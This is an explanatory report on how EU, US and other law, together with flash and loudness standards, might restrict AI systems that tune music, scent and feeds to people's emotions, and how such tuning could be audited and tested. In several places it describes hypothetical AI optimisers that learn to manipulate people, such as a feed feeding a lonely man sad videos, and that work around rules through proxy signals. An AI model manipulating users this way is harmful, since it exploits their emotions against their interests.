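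One of the European Commission's examples of a purposefully manipulative technique closely resembles the shop. In this example, which it calls "sensory manipulation", an AI system uses background audio or images to alter people's mood, for instance by making them more anxious, until their behaviour leads to significant harm. The example doesn't mention smell, and the list of subliminal stimuli includes only audio, visual and tactile media. Both are illustrative, so a scent could still count, but a lawyer arguing that it does would have no official example to cite.

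Under the guidelines, a system can be "purposefully" manipulative even if nobody intended it to be, because it can learn a manipulative technique during training. The lack of a human plan would therefore not excuse the company behind the lonely man's sad feed. The guidelines exempt manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the supplier has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The feed's behaviour would be hard to call incidental, since it keeps choosing sad videos because they work.

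Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information, so music will rarely qualify, but scent might. If a supermarket released the smell of fresh bread but baked nothing on the premises, customers could reasonably conclude that it baked bread there.

### Distorted behaviour and informed decisions

The third condition is that the system substantially reduces people's ability to decide for themselves, causing them to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. The European Commission excludes minor influence. Authorities can act before the system has distorted anyone's decisions if there are sufficient signs that it is likely to do so.

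Under the guidelines, to make an informed decision a person needs some understanding of the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. By that standard, a customer who doesn't know about the cameras isn't fully informed. But she can still read the price, try on the coat and leave, so the shop would argue that it hasn't appreciably impaired her ability to decide.

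This condition is hard to apply when the average effect is small. In the earlier example, a pleasant scent raised the number of buyers from 20 in 100 to 23. Three people made a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, but nobody can say which three. The usual legal standard is the "average" member of the targeted group, who in this example does the same thing with or without the scent. The guidelines do allow authorities to look at specific individuals when manipulation is personalised. This would help more with a feed tuned to one person than with a shop where everyone hears the same song.

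### Significant harm

The shop is least likely to meet the fourth condition, harm. Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and the European Commission lists factors for judging it, including its severity, the number of people affected, their vulnerability, and how long the harm lasts. A customer who regrets buying a €40 scarf has suffered very little harm by any of these factors.

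The number of people affected is one of the factors, but under the guidelines the effects on individuals should also "always" be material and significant. If a tuned soundtrack led three million people to waste €10 each, as in the earlier calculation, each person's loss would be trivial, so on the most natural reading the ban wouldn't apply.

The answer would be different for a betting shop whose software learned that tense music keeps customers with gambling problems at the machines, if some of them then lost their rent money. The technique is the same as the clothes shop's, but the harm is serious and the operator could easily have foreseen it. A second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm, so it wouldn't apply to the clothes shop either.

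The guidelines give the example of a music platform that infers listeners' emotions and recommends songs to match, "while avoiding excessive exposure to depressive songs". They conclude that it isn't likely to cause significant harm. The sad feed has no such safeguard, so if the man's low mood turned into depression, Article 5(1)(a) might well apply. Proving it would be difficult, because he might have become depressed anyway, and the guidelines exclude harm from outside causes that the company couldn't reasonably foresee.

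A business that breaks Article 5 of the EU AI Act can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission issued its guidelines on Article 5 two days after the bans took effect, so the guidelines rely on hypothetical examples instead of decided cases. They are also non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a definitive interpretation.

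### Reading emotions at work, at school and in shops

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act separately bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies whether or not the system causes harm. It is limited to these places because of the imbalance of power between employers and staff, and between schools and students. The Act's recitals also raise scientific doubts about these systems, citing limited reliability and differences between cultures. Barrett and her co-authors raised similar doubts in their review of facial expressions.

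A shop is a workplace for some of the people in it and not for others, which produces an odd result. These examples follow the European Commission's guidelines:

| System | Treatment under the emotion rules |
|---|---|
| Supermarket cameras track whether staff are happy | Banned |
| A call centre's software detects anger in employees' voices | Banned |
| The same software detects anger in customers' voices | Not banned |
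| A billboard adapts its adverts to passers-by's emotions | Not banned |
| A broadcaster counts how often its presenters smile | Not emotion recognition |
| A program infers emotion from written text alone | Not emotion recognition |

The clothes shop may therefore read its customers' faces but not its staff's, and it would need safeguards to keep the cameras from screening staff by accident.

Where the law doesn't ban emotion recognition, Article 50(3) still applies, and anyone who uses the technology must inform the people exposed to it. The law firm COBALT points out that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. So the shop is breaking the law after all, because it hasn't told anyone about the cameras. It could probably comply with a clear notice at the door. It's less certain whether the notice would have to mention the music and the scent, since the duty concerns the system that reads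 emotions, and a shop might describe that system without explaining what it does with the readings.

The definition leaves a larger gap, because an optimiser doesn't need to infer emotions. Emotion recognition means identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which under the guidelines includes heartbeat and EEG. Detecting a smile counts only if the system uses it to infer an emotion. The shop's software could learn that playing a certain song after a certain pattern of facial movements leads to more sales, without labelling anybody happy or sad. Its owner could then argue that this isn't emotion recognition. A regulator might disagree, but the argument is stronger for a system like ByteDance's, which tunes adverts to clicks and uses no biometric data about viewers.

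### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. It did not change the bans on manipulation and on emotion recognition at work and in education. It added bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both new bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

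The amendments also delayed the rules that matter most for systems like the clothes shop's. The AI Act classes permitted emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties such as technical documentation and risk management. These duties would have applied from August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027. A private company whose system was on the market before that date will have to comply only if the design changes significantly. A shop could argue that software which keeps retuning its music still has the same design.

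Providers of generators already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December, the same week as the new bans, to make sure that synthetic audio, images, video and text were marked as artificial. The mark could help a listener establish that AI made a soundtrack, but not that a company tuned it to her responses.

### The code for general-purpose models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have further duties. They can show that they meet these duties by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The code defines this risk as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It emphasises long conversations and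 influence that people can't reasonably detect.

The definition isn't limited to words, so it could cover a voice assistant that learns which tone makes each user comply. But the code applies only to developers of very capable general models, and a music or scent generator is unlikely to be one. An advertiser that connects a generator to click data has no duties under the code.

### Ordinary consumer law

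A regulator who wanted to act against the clothes shop's tuning would probably do better with the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It covers misleading and aggressive practices by any trader, online or offline, and doesn't require significant harm. The practice need only be likely to lead the average consumer to a buying decision she wouldn't otherwise have made.

Under the directive's general clause, the regulator would still have to show that the shop fell below the standards of professional diligence, which is difficult when shops have played music to customers for decades. The law also assumes that the average consumer is reasonably observant and well informed. The average-consumer test isn't statistical, so the regulator doesn't need to prove that a given percentage of customers changed their minds, but a court could also decide that a typical shopper isn't swayed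 by a song, regardless of the sales data.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which responds to dark patterns, influencer marketing and other practices that the older law did not anticipate. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would ban traders from designing or running online interfaces in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The Commission could later add specific designs to a blacklist. It could also fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some infringements that affect much of the EU.

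Article 10 would be easier to apply to music than the AI Act, because it requires neither an AI system nor significant harm. A shopping app that tuned its soundtrack to make people hurry could fall under it. The speakers and scent diffusers in the clothes shop aren't an online interface, so only the general rules carried over from the directive would apply to them.

The proposal is weaker on adverts tuned to a person's state of mind. Article 12 would ban adverts that use profiling to target people the trader knows are minors, or that are based on sensitive data such as health data. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment also included a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, but Article 12 omits it, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog observes. An advert aimed at someone because he seems sad could therefore fall outside the ban unless the data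 revealed something about his health.

The proposal is not law, since the Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions. If adopted, it would apply only 12 months after entering into force. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but question whether it is coherent and would protect people effectively.

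### Small losses under US law

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5(1)(a). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and music rarely does that.

Unfairness is more promising. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under the FTC's 1980 policy, a small harm to many people can count as substantial, so the three million people who wasted €10 each would have a better argument in the US than under the AI Act. They also couldn't easily have avoided an influence they didn't notice. But they would have to show that the soundtrack caused the purchases. Emotional effects alone will not ordinarily make a practice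 unfair under the same policy, so an advert that made millions of people anxious but didn't cost them money would probably be legal.

### Data from brains and bodies

Some laws restrict the measurements that a closed-loop system uses to track how people feel. These laws can be simpler to enforce than laws that require proof of what the system did to someone. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation for using software to analyse customers' emotions in recorded phone calls. The authority didn't need to show that the bank had manipulated its customers.

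Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells EEG headsets, to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one.

In the US, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed their own rules in 2025. The definitions differ. Colorado's covers data used or intended to identify people, so it might not apply to a company that used EEG only to adjust music. California's covers measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system but not information inferred from non-neural data, so it clearly includes EEG and excludes a guess about someone's feelings based on their face. Skin conductance could be argued either way, because peripheral nerves control the sweat glands but the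 sensor measures the skin.

UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It is broader than the state laws because it also addresses other bodily data that can reveal mental states.

None of these rules fits a brain encoding model such as TRIBE v2 very well, because a marketer who uses it to score an advert collects no brain data from the people who will see the advert.

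## How could a limit be written and tested?

Regulators already limit a few non-verbal stimuli, such as flashing images and loud television adverts. Software can check a video or soundtrack against the published numerical limits. Nobody has an equivalent test for music that makes people sad enough to keep watching. A limit on emotional tuning may therefore have to apply to something other than the stimulus, such as the response signal a system is designed to increase or the system's effect on people.

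### Three flashes a second

Flashing images can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. The condition affects 3 to 5% of people with epilepsy, according to *Eye-catching Effects and Epilepsy*, a guide from the ASA, Britain's advertising regulator.

W3C, which sets web standards, says nothing on a web page should flash more than three times in any second unless the flashing is faint or small (*Understanding SC 2.3.1 Three Flashes or Below Threshold*). A flash is a pair of opposite changes in brightness, such as from dark to bright and back. The changes count if each is at least 10% of the maximum brightness and the darker image is below 80% of the maximum. Flashing is small if it covers no more than a quarter of a field of view 10 degrees across, about the width of a fist at arm's length. Saturated red has a separate test because people are more sensitive to it.

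Television rules are similar but use the measured brightness of the screen. *Guidance for the reduction of photosensitive epileptic seizures caused by television* (2023), from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, counts changes in brightness of at least 20 candelas per square metre when the darker image is below 160. Under the guidance, broadcasters should avoid sequences that flash more than three times in a second over more than a quarter of the screen.

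Suppose an editor cuts between a dark kitchen and a sunlit window ten times in one second. Those ten cuts make five flashes, so the sequence breaks the rule. The coffee advert with one cut a second would pass, however tense it made people feel.

Clearcast, the company that clears British television adverts, explains in its *Flash Checklist (PSE)* that they have to pass a flash test before broadcast. Ofcom's *Section 2 Guidance Notes* (2017) lets broadcasters exceed the limits, with a warning, only if they have an editorial reason for the flashing. Live programmes are harder to check. Julian Wilkins describes how the BBC broke the rule during a performance in the live final of *The Voice UK*. A system that made new video for each viewer would have the same problem. Nobody could inspect the video in advance, so the check would have to run inside the system.

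The ITU warns that flashing for more than five seconds might be risky even if it complies with these limits. It also says that protecting the most susceptible viewers completely would spoil the picture for everyone else, and suggests fitting filters to those viewers' televisions.

### Loud adverts

In the US, an advert's average loudness may not exceed that of the programmes around it, according to the FCC's *Updates to the Commission's Rules* (2025). Television stations and pay-TV companies must comply, even when somebody else made the advert. If the FCC notifies them of a pattern of complaints, they have 30 days to carry out a 24-hour spot check. California extended the rule to streaming services on 1 July 2026, according to Fox Business' *California cracks down on loud streaming ads under new state law*.

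ATSC's *Establishing and Maintaining Audio Loudness* (2026), the latest edition of the industry standard on which the rules are based, describes how to measure loudness. A meter gives some frequencies more weight than others, averages the sound's power over the whole advert and reports the result in LKFS, where one unit equals one decibel. The usual target is −24 LKFS, with a tolerance of about 2 units either way.

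An average can hide a loud opening. Suppose a 30-second advert has three seconds at −16 LKFS and then 27 seconds at −28. The meter averages power rather than decibels, so the result is

$$10\log_{10}\frac{3\times10^{-1.6}+27\times10^{-2.8}}{30}\approx-24$$

The advert passes, although its opening is 8 decibels above the target (a rise of 10 decibels sounds about twice as loud). The FCC mentions anecdotal reports that some advertisers use this trick. It received about 750 complaints about loud television adverts in 2022 and at least 1,700 in 2024, but we can't tell from complaints how many adverts broke the rule or used the trick.

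Broadcasters would catch it by also measuring an advert's maximum short-term loudness, as the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) recommends. This measurement covers three seconds at a time.

### Why nobody has a meter for sadness

Loudness is an encouraging precedent because it is subjective too. ATSC defines it as a "perceptual quantity" that the meter only approximates. Engineers validated the measurement method by comparing its results with listeners' judgments. A regulator can therefore limit something that depends on perception if software predicts it well enough for most people.

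Sadness is probably harder to measure than loudness, although software can already estimate valence and arousal from a track. People probably agree much more about which of two sounds is louder than about which is sadder. Sadness also depends on the footage shown with the music and on the listener's memories, which a meter can't measure from the soundtrack.

Even if a regulator could measure emotional effects perfectly, it would have no obvious level at which to set the limit. Hardly anyone wants adverts to be louder than the programme, and nobody wants a seizure, so viewers lose little from strict limits on loudness and flashing images. But people seek out sad films, and a limit on sadness would block some good ones along with feeds that exploit lonely people.

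### Four places to set a limit

Suppose an investment app uses software to tune the background music it plays while people divide their savings between a stable fund and a risky one. The rules below are invented examples.

| Limit on | Sample rule | How to check it | How to game it | Harmless use it would block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stimulus | No music above 120 beats a minute | Measure the tempo | Create urgency with rising strings | A customer's own fast playlist |
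| The signals | The software may not tune music to money invested, heart rate or inferred emotion | Inspect the code, data and scores | Tune to time in the app, which may rise with money invested | Music that follows an anxious customer's heart rate to calm her |
| The effect | Tuned music may not raise the share choosing the risky fund by more than 2 percentage points | Run a randomised experiment | Test too few people, or an early version | Music that helps nervous savers take a risk they later welcome |
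| Knowledge and control | The app must explain the tuning and offer music without it | Ask users to find the switch and explain it | Make the untuned music dull | Music that helps people relax only while they aren't thinking about it |

A limit on the stimulus works for features that cause harm by themselves, such as sudden loud noises. It works badly for emotion, because an optimiser can get round it without anyone intending that. If a rule bans fast tracks, the software searches the remaining ones and keeps whatever still raises its reward. If that turns out to be music with rising strings, regulators could ban that too, but each ban would also block more pieces of ordinary music.

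For feeds, a limit on repetition might work better than a limit on each video. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* that TikTok's repeated recommendations of videos about sadness, isolation or body image could harm users' mental health. The Commission made the finding under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that the finding is not final and that officials believe it is the first enforcement action of its kind in the world.

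A regulator could set a maximum share of videos on one distressing theme and check it against the platform's logs. TikTok's internal review of a teenager's feed shows that such videos can be counted. But the platform could define the theme narrowly to stay under the maximum. The rule would also frustrate someone who wanted to watch videos about grief after a death in the family.

### Auditing what a system tries to raise

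A limit on signals requires an inspector to know what the system rewards. DSA Observatory's *Making Recommender Systems Work for People* describes a common method, in which a feed predicts the chance of each kind of engagement, multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results. With two kinds, the score is

$$\text{score} = w_{\text{finish}}\,p_{\text{finish}} + w_{\text{like}}\,p_{\text{like}}$$

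where each $p$ is a predicted probability and each $w$ is a weight. Suppose the lonely man has a 60% chance of finishing a mournful video and a 5% chance of liking it. For a cheerful video the chances are 50% and 10%. (These numbers are invented.) If both weights are 1, the mournful video wins by 0.65 to 0.60. If likes have a weight of 3, the cheerful video wins by 0.80 to 0.75. Neither formula includes sadness, so a ban on rewarding sadness would not change the result. An inspector with the weights and the predictions could still work out that the mournful video wins whenever likes have a weight below 2.

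*Better Feeds*, a 2025 proposal from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, would require platforms to publish their feeds' input data and weights, and the metrics they use to judge the teams that design those feeds. The team metrics could matter as much as the weights, because engineers who earn bonuses for increasing viewing time may keep adjusting a feed's formula until viewing time rises, even if the formula doesn't include viewing time.

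Platforms regard weights as trade secrets, so iSchools, an association of information schools, suggests that platforms could publish quartiles instead. That would protect the secret, but quartiles might be too coarse for an audit. In the example, weights of 1 and 3 could fall in the same quartile, so an auditor couldn't tell which video would rank higher. Some feeds also rank videos with a neural network, which has no short list of weights to publish.

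Existing disclosures are vaguer still. The DSA requires platforms to describe the "main parameters" of their recommenders. According to a commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, TikTok takes this to mean "broad categories of signals", while YouTube and X leave the term open to interpretation. An inspector couldn't tell from such broad categories whether a recommender would rank a mournful video above a cheerful one. Outsiders have sometimes had to rely on leaks. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that documents released by the whistleblower Frances Haugen in 2021 showed that Meta's recommender prioritized engagement over users' well-being.

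The DSA also gives researchers access to platform data, as Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* (2025) notes. Viewing logs would show how many sad videos someone watched, but not whether the videos made them sad. To find out, researchers would also need the results of randomised tests, which platforms run all the time.

When a reward model scores finished adverts, as ByteDance's does, an inspector could audit it more directly by giving it pairs of adverts that are identical except for the soundtrack. If a rule forbids tuning music to clicks, the two scores in each pair should be the same. This test needs access to the model but no human participants, so an inspector could run thousands of pairs. It would miss an advertiser who posted an advert with 12 different soundtracks and kept the one with the most clicks.

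A ban on all engagement signals would be easier to check, but users would lose more from it. Jonathan Stray argues in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement* that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something from it. A narrower rule could ban particular signals where people have a lot to lose, such as the amount staked in a betting app.

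### Notices and switches

Notices and switches interfere least with music that people like, but they rely on people using them. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings false. If the Commission is right, a switch would do little for someone who has stopped deciding what to watch.

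W3C doesn't accept an off switch as protection against flashing, because a seizure could begin before most people reached it. A low mood usually takes longer to develop, so a switch could help if the person connects the mood with the music. But a control can be effective and still hard to find, as TikTok's "Not Interested" option is. To test for this, a regulator could give a random sample of users one minute to find the switch and explain what it does, then publish the share who succeed.

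For the investment app, limiting which signals the app may use to tune its music seems the best place to start, because an inspector can check this before anyone loses money. But the company could obey the limit and still tune the music to a permitted signal that rises with the amount invested. Only an experiment on people would show whether the music changes what they do.

### A proposed experiment

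The soundtrack version of Google DeepMind's finance experiment could randomly assign people to three groups that get the same words but different music. One group would hear tuned music, another would hear untuned music of equal quality from the same generator, and the third would hear music by a human composer. Comparing the first two groups would show what tuning adds, and comparing the first and third would show whether the software influences people more than a composer does. If the composer's music affected investments just as much, a rule for AI alone would be hard to justify, though a rule for all music in investment apps might not be.

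Each group should hear at least 20 different tracks, spread evenly among its members, so that the result doesn't depend on one good melody. The researchers should choose the tuned tracks in advance, using other people's responses, so that they don't pick tracks that did well in the test only by chance.

Making the tracks equal in quality is difficult. Separate listeners could check them for faults such as distortion and abrupt endings. But these listeners should not match the tracks for pleasantness, because tuning may work by making music more pleasant, and matching would then remove the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

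To measure felt emotion, the researchers would ask participants to rate their valence and arousal. These questions might draw attention to the music, so half of each group should answer them before choosing between the funds and half afterwards. The choice needs real stakes, so each participant could receive €20, divide it between the two funds and keep whatever the investment is worth at the end.

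To measure awareness of the music's influence, the researchers would first ask participants what had influenced their choice and only then mention the music. Some people will blame the music even if it had no effect, so the researchers would need to compare answers between groups. They could also tell a random half of each group beforehand that the app may choose music to increase risky investment. If the effect were just as large in that half, a notice would not be enough protection.

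A week later, the researchers would explain the tuning and let everyone change their choice at no cost. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 people choose the risky fund with untuned music, and 20 of them later switch out of it. With tuned music, 230 choose it and 43 switch. The tuned music produced 30 extra risky investors and 23 extra switchers. If it didn't affect anyone else's regrets, about three-quarters of the people it influenced regretted their choice. This would be easy to miss, because about 81% of all the risky investors in the tuned group still endorse their choice.

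### How many people it needs

For two equal groups and an outcome on a scale, such as valence, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the effect size, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed.

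| What the experiment should detect | People in each group |
|---|---|
| A difference of $d = 0.2$ in mood | About 390 |
| A difference of $d = 0.1$ in mood | About 1,570 |
| A rise from 20% to 23% in risky choices | About 2,940 |
| A notice that cuts an effect on mood from $d = 0.2$ to 0.1 | About 3,140 in each of four groups |

The rise from 20% to 23% matches the earlier scent example, where the shift was $d = 0.108$. Detecting that shift on a scale would take about 1,350 people per group. Detecting it from a yes-or-no choice would take more than twice as many, because the choice shows only whether each person crossed the threshold. An experiment large enough to detect a change in mood could therefore easily miss the change in behaviour that came with it.

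If a company passes whenever its experiment finds "no significant effect", it has a reason to recruit as few people as possible. With 100 people per group, the experiment would fail to detect a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations about seven times in ten. A better rule would require the whole 95% confidence interval for the effect to lie below the limit. If the limit is 0.1 standard deviations and tuning has no effect, a company would need about 1,570 people per group for an 80% chance of passing.

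### More rounds and longer exposure

A test of one version can't show what further tuning would do. The researchers could save the tracks from the 1st, 10th and 50th rounds and randomly assign new people to hear them during the same month. If the effect were still growing at round 50, a result from round 1 would be a poor guide to the product's effect a year later. Progress might also level off, as it did in DarwinTunes. The experiment would again need about 1,570 people per round to detect growth of 0.1 between two rounds.

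This shortcut works only when the system tunes for a whole audience. If it adapts to each listener, every participant must go through the full sequence. The comparison group could hear music adapted to another participant's responses, as the Colombian researchers recommended for EEG.

Some effects may take months to appear. Northwestern University describes a two-month experiment on the social network Bluesky in which changing the ranking affected what people saw more clearly than what they did. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to run "holdout" experiments, which exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months, and to have independent auditors check them.

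Holdouts would provide the random assignment and long exposure that most studies of tuning lack. They would still need better outcome measures, because the proposal leaves each platform to choose and publish its own measures of "long-term user value". A platform could measure whether people still use the app a year later, which would count a habit they regret as a success. Asking people to rate their mood, and later whether they endorse their use of the app, would make it harder to count such a habit as a success.

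Holdouts could also underestimate the effect of tuning. People in the exempt group would still see videos by creators who had copied tuned videos, so the two groups' feeds would be more alike. If the design change is a safety feature, the exempt group goes without it for a year, as some American teenagers did in TikTok's test. An independent reviewer should be able to end a holdout early.

### Small averages and vulnerable people

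An average effect of $d = 0.02$ is tiny, but it can change many people's choices when the audience is large. If tuned music moved everyone by that amount, the share choosing the risky fund would rise from 20% to about 20.6%, or roughly 560,000 extra people among 100 million users. A limit could therefore be stricter for companies with larger audiences.

Alternatively, the music might have no effect on 98% of people and move the other 2% by one standard deviation. The average effect would be the same 0.02 standard deviations, and an experiment on the general public would need about 39,000 people per group to detect it. A large platform could run that experiment, but few outside researchers could. If they knew who the 2% were and tested only them, fewer than 20 people per group would be enough.

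A limit on the average effect would allow this music. Flash limits avoid the problem because they aim to protect the small minority of viewers who could have a seizure. The Knight-Georgetown Institute similarly proposes that platforms measure harm to at-risk groups and publish the results.

To do that, a platform would have to know who is at risk, perhaps from data about gambling or depression, but it could use the same data to find people who are easy to influence. Researchers could avoid giving platforms such data by recruiting volunteers through clinics and keeping the records themselves.

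### Testing without causing distress

The safest way to study a harmful system is to switch it off for some of the people who already use it. Researchers could recruit users of a tuned feed, turn off the tuning for a random half and ask whether they feel better. The experiment wouldn't show anyone anything more distressing than usual. This method works only for systems already in use, so it can't prevent the harm they do before the study.

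For a new system, researchers could start with mild emotions, such as calm or excitement, and small sums of money, although such tests might understate the effect on someone who is grieving or in debt. Participants should consent beforehand to hearing music that may change their mood and to learning the full purpose of the study later. This is much fuller consent than Facebook got by relying on its general data policy. People with depression should take part only with clinical support.

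Tuning complicates consent because nobody can describe in advance the track a system will make in round 50. The researchers could listen to each batch first and have the system stop whenever a participant's rating of how pleasant they feel falls below a set level. A company that can build this stopping rule into an experiment could also build it into the product, if users are willing to rate their mood.
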